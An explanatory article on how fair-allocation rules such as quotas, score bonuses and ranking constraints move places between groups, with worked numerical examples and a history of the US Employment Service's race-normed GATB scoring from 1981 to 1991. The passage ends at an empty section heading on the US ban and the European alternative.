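# Limits on moving scores and places from overrepresented to underrepresented groups in fair allocation and ranking

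## What it means to move places or scores between groups, and how the amount can be limited

Schools, employers, lenders and online platforms often score applicants with a test, a formula or a statistical model, then give scarce places to the highest scorers until none are left. Some social groups often end up with a smaller share of the places than of the applicants, and many institutions have changed their rules to favour those groups. India has reserved government jobs and public university seats for such groups since the 1950s, under a system that *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action* (2023) describes as the most intricate of its kind in the world. *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (2023), by the economists Oğuzhan Çelebi and Joel Flynn, gives other examples. Chicago reserves places at its selective high schools for students from different socioeconomic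 groups, church-run schools in Britain award priority points by religion, and many countries gave health workers priority for Covid-19 vaccines.

Each of these is a transfer, meaning a change in a scoring or allocation rule that gives one group more places, points or benefit and another group less. Designers, courts and researchers have set many limits on how large a transfer may be. These limits can be compared by measuring gains and losses from the unconstrained allocation, which is the result of choosing by score alone, with no fairness rule.

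A group is underrepresented if its share of the places is below its share of a reference pool, usually the applicants, and overrepresented if its share is above. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (Gale and Marian, 2023) compares a group's share of those selected with its share of the whole pool. If 30 percent of the pool has a low income but only 20 percent of those selected do, a tenth of the places would have to move to low-income applicants for the shares to match. The paper applies a typical high-school admission formula to the records of about 80,000 New York seventh graders, 70 percent of whom qualified as low-income. In the top 5 percent, the low-income share was 25 percentage points lower than in the whole group.

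Other comparison pools give different answers. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the example of an image search for "CEO", where a user may expect the proportion of women on the page to match the proportion among actual chief executives, a pool outside the list of candidate images. According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), European Union law requires anyone who favours an underrepresented group to link the measure to the existing pool of applicants. An employer can look balanced against one pool and unbalanced against another, so disputes about the size of a transfer are sometimes about which pool to use.

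### Ten applicants and four places

Suppose a school has four places and ten applicants, six from group A and four from group B.

| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Group | A | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |

If places are assigned by score alone, they go to the applicants who scored 95, 90, 85 and 82. Group A gets three places and group B gets one, for a total score of 352. Group B makes up 40 percent of the applicants but gets 25 percent of the places, so it is underrepresented.

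Now the school sets a minimum share of two places for group B. It loses the fewest points by replacing the 85 with the 75. The total drops by 10 points, or 2.8 percent, to 342. Economists call this percentage loss the price of fairness. With a minimum of three places, the 65 also replaces the 90, and the total is 317, a loss of 35 points or 9.9 percent. A fourth place for B would lower the total by another 45 points. Each additional place lowers the total by more than the one before, because each swap removes a higher score from A and adds a lower one from B.

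When there are few places, moving one changes the groups' shares a lot. With two places, group B holds 50 percent, which is more than its 40 percent of the pool, and A becomes the underrepresented group. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, has a similar problem. By score alone, half of A and a quarter of B are selected, and the rule flags B. With two places for B, the rates are a third for A and a half for B, and the rule flags A. No division of four places among these ten people satisfies the rule. With larger pools, the rule works as a partial correction. In the model of *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), it produces a selection between choice by score alone and equal selection rates.

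### A minimum share and a bonus are two forms of one rule

Instead of setting a minimum share, the school could add a bonus of b points to every score in group B. The 75 overtakes the 85 once b exceeds 10, and the 65 overtakes the 90 once b exceeds 25. Any bonus above 10 and below 25 therefore gives B exactly two places, which go to the same two people as under the minimum share.

Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, prove that for every bonus there is a quota that selects exactly the same candidates, and vice versa. Both rules amount to a separate cut-off for each group. In the example, with two places for B, group A's cut-off lies between 85 and 90 and group B's between 65 and 75. The bonus is the distance between the two cut-offs, which is at least 85 − 75 = 10 and at most 90 − 65 = 25. *Learning to be Fair* (2021)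 also arrives at one cut-off per group, as the optimal rule when a decision is a plain yes or no and the designer cares about the balance between groups.

The mathematics of optimisation gives the bonus a second meaning. Write sᵢ for the score of applicant i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the applicant gets a place and 0 if not. Write n(B) for the number of places that go to group B. The school wants the largest total Σ sᵢxᵢ, with four places to fill and n(B) at least m. Lagrange's method removes the minimum from the list of constraints and puts a price λ on it instead:

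Σ sᵢxᵢ + λ(n(B) − m)

Every selected member of B adds exactly 1 to n(B), so the same expression reads

(sum of sᵢxᵢ over A) + (sum of (sᵢ + λ)xᵢ over B) − λm

The last term is a constant, so maximising the expression is the same as selecting by score after adding λ points to each score in B. The multiplier on the share constraint is therefore the bonus. Suppose that for some positive λ the top four by adjusted score include exactly m members of B. Then no other choice that meets the minimum can have a higher total score, because it would also have a higher value of the full expression, which the top four already maximise. The multiplier also determines how much total score can be given up for each additional place for B. Giving B a second place lowers the total by 10 points and a third lowers it by another 25, so a λ between 10 and 25 gives B the second place but not the third.

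*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) extends the result to hiring, where the employer learns a candidate's quality only by paying for an interview. If the two groups must receive equal numbers of jobs on average, the best policy raises the value of everyone in one group by λ and lowers the value of everyone in the other by the same λ. In the school example, any λ between 5 and 12.5 would work, since only the difference between the two groups' adjustments matters. This keeps the order within each group the same. If the rule applies to interviews instead of jobs, the policy adjusts the cost of interviewing, which can reorder candidates within a group.

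A requirement on an average can also make a random choice necessary. If B must receive 2.5 places on average, λ has to be exactly 25, so the 65 ties with the 90 and the school tosses a coin to choose between them. Aminian and colleagues prove that a single constraint of this type never requires more than a random choice between two ways of breaking ties.

Bonuses and minimum shares give different results when the school must fix its rule before it sees the scores. Suppose the school announces a bonus of 17 points. If everyone in B then scores 10 points above expectation, B gets three places; if everyone in B scores 10 points below, B gets one. A minimum share of two gives B two places in either case. *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* calls the advantage of a quota a guarantee effect, because the number of places is fixed, and the advantage of a bonus a positive selection effect, because it admits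 more of the group in years when the group does well.

Çelebi and Flynn (2025) prove that a bonus is optimal only for an authority with no aversion to risk over diversity, and a quota only for one with extreme aversion. For authorities in between, they propose a bonus that changes with the number of group members already admitted. Their 2023 draft estimates the possible gain for Chicago's exam schools at 37.5 percent of the district's loss from failing to admit a diverse class. This estimate is rough because it depends on preferences they inferred from the district's own policy. The danger of a badly set bonus is better documented. Gale and Marian report that in Paris, where officials chose the points more or less by hand, one high school ended up with 83 percent low-income students when the goal was 40 percent.

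### What a limit can apply to

To limit the size of a transfer, a designer must first choose what to measure. The table gives the main measures for the ten applicants.

| | One place for B (score alone) | Two places for B | Three places for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of places | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Bonus that gives this result | none | above 10, below 25 | above 25, below 45 |
| Largest score gap | 0 | 10 | 25 |
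| Largest fall in rank (new rank ÷ old rank) | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Total loss | 0 | 10 (2.8%) | 35 (9.9%) |
| Group A's places and summed score | 3 (270) | 2 (185) | 1 (95) |

The most direct limit sets a floor L and a ceiling U on B's share, so that L ≤ n(B) ≤ U. A ceiling of two stops the transfer at the middle column, however the scores are judged. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) sets such bounds for every top k of a ranking, so that B's minimum cannot be met by placing its members only at the bottom of the list.

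In the example, capping group A at two places selects the same four people as setting a minimum for B. But if the applicant who scored 82 had been B's only one, the cap would leave a place empty, while a reserved place could revert to group A. The difference matters more in systems with many schools, because a student whom a cap shuts out of one school goes on to compete for places at another. *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (2026) describes a 2012 theorem by the economist Fuhito Kojima that tightening a cap on the majority can harm every member of the group it is meant to help, and a 2013 result that reserved places solve this problem. According to *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (2021), the two policies match the same students when planners put the reserved places in the schools for which minority students compete hardest, or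 when there are enough desirable schools for everyone.

A limit on the bonus has the form b ≤ b*. With b* = 5 nothing changes in the example, and with b* = 20 group B can get two places but never three, even if the school would like three. India has a real case. *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy* describes a Supreme Court ruling on elite educational institutions that amounted to a 10-point advantage for one category, the Other Backward Classes, in place of seats reserved for them alone. (In the example 10 points would produce a tie between the 75 and the 85.)

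Mathioudakis and colleagues also find a natural limit on the bonus. Once it equalises the two groups' admission rates, adding more points lowers the expected performance of the admitted students and opens a disparity in the other direction. On data from a sought-after engineering degree in Chile, the best bonuses were 30 points for low income and 35 for a public-school background, on a scale where the top applicant had about 833. These bonuses nearly closed the gaps in admission rates, with little loss in predicted first-year grades.

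A limit on the score gap applies to individuals and requires that s(displaced) − s(selected instead) ≤ g. If g is 15 and the minimum share is three, the person scoring 75 may replace the one scoring 85, but the person scoring 65 may not replace the one scoring 90, so B gets only two places. A bonus of b already guarantees that no gap exceeds b, because a member of B is selected over someone else only if sⱼ + b is at least the rejected person's score. The actual gap can be much smaller than b, as when a bonus of 24 produces a gap of 10.

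One can also count the pairs in which someone with a higher score gets no place and someone with a lower score gets one, which economists call justified envy. There are three such pairs when B gets two places and nine when it gets three.

For ranked lists, a designer may limit how far anyone falls. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) requires that every candidate's new rank be at most γ times their old rank, and calls the smallest γ that works the underranking. Suppose the new list puts the four selected applicants first, in score order, and the rest behind them. With two places for B, the applicant who scored 85 falls from third to fifth, a factor of 1.67. With three, the applicant who scored 90 falls from second to fifth, a factor of 2.5. A limit of γ = 2 allows the first drop but not the second. The applicant who scored 85 would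 still lose their place under this limit, because a drop from third to fifth is small as a ratio but moves them out of the top four.

Position in a ranking matters even when nobody is turned away. Singh and Joachims imagine six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If the applicants are ranked by score, a standard formula for how attention declines down a list gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, although the groups' average scores differ by only 0.03.

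A limit on the total loss has the form (T₀ − T) / T₀ ≤ ε, where T₀ is the unconstrained total and T is the total under the fairness rule. With ε at 5 percent, B can have two places but not three. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) works through a similar case with eight college applicants, half of them women. The top four by score include one woman. Proportional representation requires two, so a woman who scored 8 replaces a man who scored 10, and the total falls from 47 to 45, a loss of 4.3 percent.

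A designer can also weigh loss against imbalance instead of setting a fixed limit. *Towards Data-Driven Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty* (2020) picks the bonus that minimises the fall in the average admitted score plus a weight w times the difference in admission rates. In the school example, a second place for B lowers the average by 2.5 points and reduces the difference in rates from 0.25 to about 0.17, so it is worthwhile only if w exceeds 30. A third place is not worthwhile at any weight, because it raises both the loss and the difference.

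Finally, the limit can protect group A, which gives up the places. If S(A) is the summed score of A's selected members and S₀(A) is its unconstrained value, the rule is S(A) ≥ (1 − δ) S₀(A). Giving B two places lowers A's total from 270 to 185, a loss of 31 percent, and giving B three raises the loss to 65 percent. A δ of one third therefore allows B two places but not three.

A limit on the difference between groups does not stop any group's total from falling. *The Attention Market* (2026), for example, bounds the difference in accumulated score between any two groups. Under such a bound, the school could admit only the applicants who scored 95 and 82 and leave two places empty, which would reduce the difference from 188 points to 13. Philosophers call this levelling down.

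Protecting every group at once is difficult. *Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that block risky payments or loans. It counts an objection whenever another accepted rule would have let the blocked person through on the same budget. On ten families of public data, every repair fitted to a group objective raised the level of objections in at least one group. The paper's proposed method scales down all the contested blocks by one common factor. It kept every group at or below its starting level, removed about half of the objections and retained 94.6 percent of the losses prevented, on average. However, it met both of its operating targets in only 57 of 240 test cells, so results varied a good deal around the average.

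### Fixed places and growing budgets

When there are only four places, giving one to an applicant means refusing another. Dur et al. (2020) attribute the controversy over affirmative action to the fact that favouring one group inevitably disadvantages another. A limit on the transfer can reduce this disadvantage or shift it to different people, but can eliminate it only by preventing the transfer entirely.

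Adding places can equalize selection rates without displacing anyone already selected. Suppose the school adds a fifth place and gives it to the applicant who scored 75. All four original winners keep their places, and half of each group now gets in. If all five places had been given by score alone, however, the fifth would have gone to the applicant who scored 80, and the total would be 432 instead of 427. Someone still bears the burden of the extra place, perhaps taxpayers or the other students in a fuller classroom, but it no longer has to fall on one rejected applicant. Aminian and colleagues found in simulations that small increases in capacity recovered much of what the employer lost under their constraints. Another approach is to change people's chances before anyone ranks them, through measures such as training and outreach, which *hyperFA*IR* (2025) calls "soft" affirmative action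 and distinguishes from quotas.

Rules can also leave places unfilled. India uses hard reserves for some groups, so an unfilled reserved position may not go to anyone else. This hurts the applicants who would have taken it and benefits nobody. In simulations by Aminian and colleagues, an employer who had to hire equal numbers from two groups sometimes left jobs vacant when one group's scores were heavily biased.

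### Why people dispute the limit

Much of the disagreement is about what a score means. If the score measures exactly what the school wants, the school loses 10 points of it by replacing the applicant who scored 85 with the one who scored 75. If the test scores group B too low, some or all of that loss isn't real. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite a study of nearly 25,000 US law students in which students of colour had much lower admission-test results than white students, but the difference in their later chances of passing the bar exam was too small to justify the gap in admission rates. In their own Chilean data, students with the same admission score went on to quite different first-year results. They note that this could be a reason to build better tests, or to rely less on tests and open more places to disadvantaged applicants. Other people think a higher score earns a place, whatever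 it predicts. For them, justified envy is wrong in itself, even if the applicant who scored 75 would have done just as well.

The applicant scoring 95 keeps a place in every column of the table, while the applicant scoring 85 loses theirs when B gets a second place. Limiting the total loss doesn't prevent this, because a 2.8 percent loss for the school can include one applicant losing their place entirely. For this reason, Gorantla and colleagues argue for looking at the worst-off individual, especially in recruitment, school admissions and health care. Others see such losses as the way the policy works. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) rejects the common aim of minimising the number of times a lower-priority student gets in ahead of a higher-priority one, and treats reserved places as a "budget" for such cases, to use to the greatest effect.

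The two aims can lead to different admissions from the same applicants and reserve. Suppose a school has five places, one of them reserved for group B. If it fills the reserved place first, that place goes to the B applicant who scored 82, the open places go to the applicants who scored 95, 90, 85 and 80, and no one has justified envy. If it fills the open places first, the applicant with 82 wins one of them on score, the reserved place goes to the B applicant with 75, and the applicant with 80 is rejected.

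People disagree most deeply over whether an institution may consider group membership at all. Someone who thinks it may not will reject any transfer, however small, since even a one-point bonus treats two people with equal scores differently. Dur et al. see this view behind the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision to prohibit racial quotas in public school admissions, and they connect the decision with a wider movement to define diversity in terms other than race. Chicago's exam schools, for instance, now consider the socioeconomic character of a student's census tract. India's courts, by contrast, have long accepted reservations by group and have argued mostly about their form and extent.

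## Scoring job seekers within their own racial group: the US Employment Service, 1981 to 1991

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supported a network of state job offices where employers listed vacancies and job seekers registered for work. From 1981 the Service encouraged these offices to rank applicants by an aptitude test, comparing each applicant only with people of the same racial or ethnic group. This practice is called within-group scoring, though its opponents called it race-norming. In 1986 the Department of Justice, which regarded it as intentional racial discrimination, threatened to sue. The two departments agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council had examined it. In 1989 the committee recommended that the government continue adjusting scores, but objected to the method the government was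 using.

### How a raw score became a percentile

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) dates from the 1940s and tests cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. For decades state offices used it little, and only to check that applicants met certain minimum scores. By 1980 research had convinced the Service that the test predicted performance in almost every job, and that employers would gain most by hiring the highest scorers first.

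Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half of one. (In a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation below the average outscores about 16 percent of people.) In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), an article against the practice, Linda Gottfredson describes the legal bind this created for employers. In 1971 the Supreme Court had ruled, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, that employers could not use a test with very different results for different races unless they could show that the job required it. But an employer who evened out the results by preferring minority applicants could be sued by non-minority applicants. The Service feared that most employers would avoid the test, so it removed the gaps from the scores.

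The National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program* describes how a local office was supposed to work. Applicants took the test in groups, and staff entered their scores in a file, by computer if the office had one. When an employer placed an order, staff assigned the job to one of five broad "job families", searched the file from the highest score in that family down, and called people in. Veterans had priority. Job seekers had to visit the office three times to get a first referral. Forty states introduced the system in at least one office, usually alongside the old procedures.

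Before recording an applicant's results in the file, staff combined them into five scores, one for each job family, with different weights on the three kinds of skill. They then converted each score to a percentile using a table for the applicant's own group. There were separate tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and "other", a category made up mostly of white and Asian people. In the family that covered many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

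According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989), a Black applicant in Job Family IV with 283 points and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile within their own racial group, so they had the same place in the queue. An office that referred everyone from the 70th percentile up was in effect giving Black applicants a 44-point bonus at that level.

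The adjustment had no size limit. It removed the whole difference between the group averages, however large that difference was.

The adjustment also depended on the quality of the tables. The Service built them from samples of people who already held jobs and had taken the test in earlier studies, which the committee called "idiosyncratic convenience samples". It also pooled all the jobs before it calculated the gap. In the committee's example of the problem this causes, four minority applicants for one job score 7, 12, 17 and 20, and two majority applicants score 18 and 22. For a second job, two minority applicants score 15 and 19, and four majority applicants score 19, 23, 25 and 25. The gap between the averages is 6 points in each job but 7 points when the jobs are pooled, because a larger share of the majority applicants are in the job where both groups score higher on average. A 7-point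 adjustment would therefore be too generous in both jobs.

The committee looked for this effect in data on 72 real jobs. With a cut-off that would accept half of the white workers, within-group scoring accepted a median of 55 percent of the minority workers. The excess is small and might disappear among applicants, whose scores may differ more between groups than the scores of people already hired.

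### How well the test predicted

The usual measure of a job test is its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. It is 0 if the scores predict nothing and 1 if they predict perfectly. The committee estimated that the GATB's validity averaged .30, with about nine jobs in ten between .20 and .40. At .30, someone who scores at the 16th percentile has a 38 percent chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62 percent chance. The test is useful to an employer with many applicants, but its predictions are wrong for many individuals.

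Most of the evidence on performance came from supervisors' ratings. The best of the five pilot studies the committee reviewed directly measured the output of 751 sewing machine operators on piecework and found validities averaging about .20. New workers with scores in the top quarter took 13.6 weeks to reach a standard rate of production, compared with 16.4 weeks for those in the bottom quarter.

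The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* compared how well the test predicted job performance for Black and white workers in 72 studies. Without the statistical corrections behind the .30 estimate, the average correlation was .19 for white workers and .12 for Black workers, and in a quarter of the studies the correlation for Black workers was .03 or less. However, a single prediction formula for everyone tended to slightly overestimate the performance of Black workers as a group, by a median of 0.05 standard deviations for low scorers and 0.18 for high scorers.

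Biased ratings could produce the same pattern. In a review of 74 studies, supervisors of both races tended to rate workers of their own race higher. A second review found that the racial gap was about as large on objective measures, such as output and accidents, as in ratings, so prejudice among supervisors probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### The carpenters

To show how imperfect prediction affects two groups with different average scores, the committee used a study of 136 working carpenters, 91 white and 45 Black. It chose arbitrary cutoffs to divide them into those who passed or failed the test, and into those with good or poor ratings from their supervisors.

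| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor at the job | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

An office that referred only carpenters who passed the test would have turned away 11 of the 71 good white carpenters (15 percent) and 8 of the 16 good Black ones (50 percent). It would also have referred 45 percent of the poor white carpenters but only 17 percent of the poor Black ones. By this reading, the test is unfair to Black workers.

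An employer knows an applicant's test result and wants to predict how well they will do the job. Of the 69 white carpenters who passed, 9 were poor at the job, or 13 percent. Of the 13 Black carpenters who passed, 5 were poor at it, or 38 percent. Among those who failed, half of the white carpenters and a quarter of the Black ones did good work. Because passing predicted good work less reliably for Black carpenters than for white ones, the test is, by this reading, unfair to white workers.

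Both sets of percentages come from the same eight numbers. The first set divides by the number of people who do the job equally well, and the second by the number with the same test result.

The example is small, and it is unusual because the gap on the job was nearly as wide as the gap on the test. Supervisors rated 78 percent of the white carpenters good and 36 percent of the Black ones. The research the committee reviewed generally found much smaller gaps on the job than on tests, so a table for a typical job would still show the first kind of unfairness but much less of the second.

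### Equal scores or equal performers

The committee distinguished two meanings of fairness. A test has predictive fairness if people with equal scores perform equally well on average, regardless of group. This meaning is older, and most testing specialists accept it, at least as a minimum. A test has performance fairness if people who perform equally well have equal chances of passing. A test can be fair in both senses only if it predicts performance perfectly or if the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance.

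Suppose test scores and job performance are measured in standard deviations from the white average, and scores are equally spread in both groups. If the test is perfectly fair as a predictor, anyone with score x, Black or white, has an expected performance of r × x, where r is the test's validity. So if the average Black applicant scores m below the average white applicant, the average Black worker performs only r × m below the average white worker. With r at 0.3 and m at 1, a gap of 1 standard deviation on the test goes with a gap of 0.3 on the job.

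Now take a white worker and a Black worker with the same performance, y. The white worker's expected score is ry. The Black worker's performance is y + rm above the Black average, so the expected score is r(y + rm) above the Black average score, which is −m:

−m + r(y + rm) = ry − (1 − r²)m

The two workers do the job equally well, but the Black worker's expected score is lower by (1 − r²)m, which is zero only if r is 1 or m is 0.

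Its effect on individuals is large. Suppose r is .3, m is 1, the distributions are bell-shaped, and an office refers only people who score as high as the top fifth of white applicants. Among people who would perform exactly at the white average on the job, a white applicant has a 19 percent chance of reaching the cut-off and a Black applicant has a 3 percent chance, even though the test is unbiased. The committee stressed that the same thing happens to low scorers of every race, and that Black applicants suffer more from it because a larger share of them have low scores.

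For this reason the committee rejected part of the argument made by Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Seymour had told the committee that the test underpredicted Black workers' performance and amounted to affirmative action for whites. The committee disagreed that the test underpredicted their performance but agreed that its errors fell mostly on Black workers.

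### A smaller adjustment

The same formula gives the adjustment that would make a test fair to equal performers. Within-group scoring adds the full gap, m, to each minority score. The committee's alternative, the performance-based adjustment, adds only (1 − r²)m. This is 96 percent of the gap at a validity (r) of .2, 91 percent at .3 and 84 percent at .4. With a perfect test, it would be zero.

The performance-based adjustment thus limits how many points move, and the limit is tighter the more valid the test is. For the GATB the limit would have had little effect, shrinking the 44-point difference in Job Family IV to about 40. The committee slightly preferred within-group scoring because it was easier to run, but suggested that the smaller adjustment might be easier to defend in court. It also warned that overstating the test's validity would make the adjustment too small.

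Either adjustment gives up predictive fairness. If 0.91 standard deviations are added to every Black applicant's score, an employer who sees equal scores should expect the Black applicant to perform about 0.27 standard deviations lower (0.91 × 0.3).

### Four ways to decide whom to refer

The committee compared four rules for choosing which applicants to send to an employer. An office could take applicants in order of raw score, within-group percentile or performance-based score, or it could set a minimum score and pick at random from everyone above it. The committee described the system before 1981 as using this last rule.

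It calculated the results first on the assumption that the test predicts equally well for both groups, and then on the assumption that it slightly overpredicts the performance of minority workers (shown in brackets below). The average minority score is 0.9 standard deviations below the majority's, and the office refers 20 percent of majority applicants in every case. The correlations are lower than .30 because they are uncorrected and come from the 72 studies that reported results by race.

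| Referral rule | Correlation with job performance | Minority applicants referred | Output lost, as % of a year's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | .22 (.23) | 4% (3%) | none |
| Within-group percentile | .20 (.18) | 20% (18%) | 0.6 (1.4) |
| Performance-based score | .20 (.19) | 19% (16%) | 0.6 (1.1) |

The last column applies a formula that the committee took from the psychologist Hubert Brogden. The yearly gain per worker from hiring by test score, compared with hiring at random, is r × s × A, where r is the correlation in the table, s is the standard deviation of workers' output, and A is the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations. The committee put s at about 20 percent of wages for the jobs that the Service filled, and A at 1.40, the average score of the top fifth. A drop in the correlation from .22 to .20 then reduces the gain by 0.02 × 20 × 1.40, or about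 0.6 percent of wages.

Adjusting the scores removes about a tenth of the gain from testing under the first assumption and about a fifth under the second. The committee called such losses trivial for an employer who hires one applicant in three, but thought they would matter much more to one with ten or twenty candidates for each job.

The minimum score did worst. Its correlation fell to between .09 and .13, depending on the cut-off, which by the same formula costs 2.5 to 3.6 percent of wages. It also did not raise minority referrals by much. It was the only race-neutral alternative to raw scores.

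The Service had advertised far larger sums. The psychologist John Hunter had estimated for it that referring people strictly by test score would raise output by about $80 billion a year. He assumed a validity of .5, a spread in output of 40 percent of wages, and employers who could hire the best tenth of applicants. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, the committee replaced all three figures and estimated a gain of $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Even that would not be a gain for the country, because a good worker hired by one firm is no longer available to another. The committee published its estimate reluctantly and advised the Service to stop quoting dollar figures.

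The committee held the referral rate for majority applicants fixed at 20 percent, which hides their losses. In practice an employer asks for a certain number of people, so referring more minority applicants means referring fewer majority applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 300 of them from minority groups, the share the committee assumed. By raw score the office refers 140 majority and 12 minority applicants. If it refers the same number by within-group percentile, it sends about 106 majority and 46 minority applicants. So 34 majority applicants, roughly a quarter of the 140, lose their referrals, while the employer loses 0.5 to 1.5 percent of wages. That loss is small because the test predicts job performance only weakly, so the people on either side of the cut-off are nearly interchangeable to the employer.

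To protect applicants who would otherwise lose their chance of referral, the committee proposed a longer list, which it called the Combined Rules Referral Plan. The office would refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or within-group percentile. In the committee's example, an employer with two openings asks for four people. The raw-score list has three white applicants and one Black applicant, and the within-group list has one white applicant and three Black applicants. The combined list includes all six people on the two lists, three white and three Black.

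This is like adding a fifth place to the school in the earlier example, except that the number of jobs stays at two. The committee conceded that white applicants could still complain that the extra names reduced their chances. It also saw an advantage in letting employers make the final choice between predicted performance and racial balance.

The committee was more critical of a method that changes the test itself. To settle a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois agreed to build its licensing exams for insurance agents from questions on which Black and white candidates did about equally well, wherever it could find them. Over three years the gap in results narrowed only modestly. The questions with the smallest gaps tend to be very easy or very hard, and the settlement discouraged using the very hard ones. The committee thought that choosing questions this way would also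 make a test a worse measure of ability for everybody.

### The case for adjusting, and the case against

The committee argued for adjusting scores on technical and moral grounds. It said that the errors of a weak test fall mainly on able people in low-scoring groups, and that correcting for this would reduce job performance only slightly. Using raw scores would exclude minority applicants "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance. The committee also held that the test's failings should not add to the burdens of groups that already suffered from past and present discrimination.

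The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* also sets out the broader arguments for preferential treatment. Supporters say that centuries of legal subordination put Black Americans at a disadvantage that equal rules cannot now remove, and that fair competition requires more equal starting points. Some add that preference is nothing new in American policy. The Employment Service itself was already moving veterans to the front of the queue.

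The Justice Department objected to the score adjustments regardless of how well the test worked. William Bradford Reynolds, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, held that the Constitution and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protect individuals, and that government may prefer people by race only as a last resort, to remedy serious discrimination by a particular employer. The Service adjusted scores for every employer, whether or not that employer had ever discriminated. People who shared Reynolds's view argued that applicants who had done nothing wrong should not be disadvantaged because of the wrongs of others.

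The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, said that ranking minority applicants only against each other implies that they cannot compete with everyone else, according to JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race Norming*.

Gottfredson argues that the committee passed off a political choice as a scientific one, since nothing in the statistics gives a reason to prefer fairness to equal performers over fairness in prediction. She also argues that the adjustment does not match the problem it is meant to correct. The errors affect low scorers of every race, but the adjustment goes to every Black and Hispanic applicant and to nobody else, and in a system that takes the top scorers first it mostly helps the higher scorers in those groups. Finally, she objects that the committee's calculations gave no weight to the white and Asian applicants whom adjustment displaces.

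She then reworks the carpenters' figures, supposing that the office raises the Black carpenters' scores until they have about the same chance of passing as equally good white carpenters. The number of good Black carpenters who fail would drop from 8 to 2, but the number of poor ones who pass would rise from 5 to 17. Of the Black carpenters who pass, 55 percent would then be poor at the job, against 13 percent of the white ones. Equalising the chances of good carpenters would also leave poor Black carpenters more likely to pass than poor white ones, at 59 percent against 45 percent.

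Her arithmetic is right, and the committee did not publish this side of the calculation. But the gap in job ratings is unusually wide among carpenters, so the result is harsher than it would be in most jobs.

She also accuses the committee of underestimating the test's validity, and says later research confirmed this. Under the committee's formula, a lower validity justifies a larger adjustment, but even at Hunter's figure of .5 the formula calls for removing 75 percent of the gap. A higher validity does more to undermine the committee's other claim, that adjustment causes only a small loss, because both the gain from testing and the loss from adjustment grow with validity.

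Against the charge of disguise, the committee wrote that statistics alone could not settle the question, and it openly described its preferred rules as race-conscious. But it also claimed "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores, which goes further than its analysis does. The calculations show how large an adjustment must be to equalise the chances of people who would perform equally well, and roughly how much is lost by making it. They do not show whether that kind of equality is desirable, which is what Reynolds and the committee disagreed about.

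### The hidden adjustment

The committee and its critics largely agreed that the Service disclosed too little about the adjustment. It sent employers a percentile and an explanation of the method, but not the conversion tables, and it did not say which applicants' scores it had adjusted. According to Gottfredson, applicants never knew about the adjustment, and few employers understood it even when told. *Civil Rights* (1991), an article in Reason magazine that was hostile to the practice, describes a Virginia job seeker who received a handout saying that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49 percent of test-takers nationwide. This was false, because within-group scoring compared him only with test-takers of his own racial group.

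The committee called it deceptive not to tell applicants. It said employers were likely to assume, wrongly, that two people with the same percentile had the same raw score and would perform equally well. It also foresaw that some applicants might claim minority status at the job office to get a higher score and then say nothing about it at the workplace.

It recommended that the Service report two numbers to both employers and applicants: the within-group percentile, labeled with the group's name, and the applicant's chance of performing better than the average worker, calculated from the raw score. In its examples, a Black applicant at the 50th percentile of the Black group has a 40 percent chance, and a white applicant at the 50th percentile of the "other" group has a 50 percent chance. Employers would see the adjustment and also see that a large difference in percentiles predicts only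 a small difference in job performance.

The committee did not predict how a court would rule. Judges had approved some race-conscious scoring, including a fixed bonus of 250 points for minority candidates in a New York prison service exam, but had struck down other schemes. The Service also might not be able to defend the scores as an employer's affirmative action, because it was not the employer.

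The Labor Department did not adopt the committee's plan. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993), the department proposed to suspend the test for two years and look for ways to improve its validity, but Congress outlawed score adjustments by race in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 before the department issued a final order.

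## The US ban on adjusting scores by group, and the European alternative

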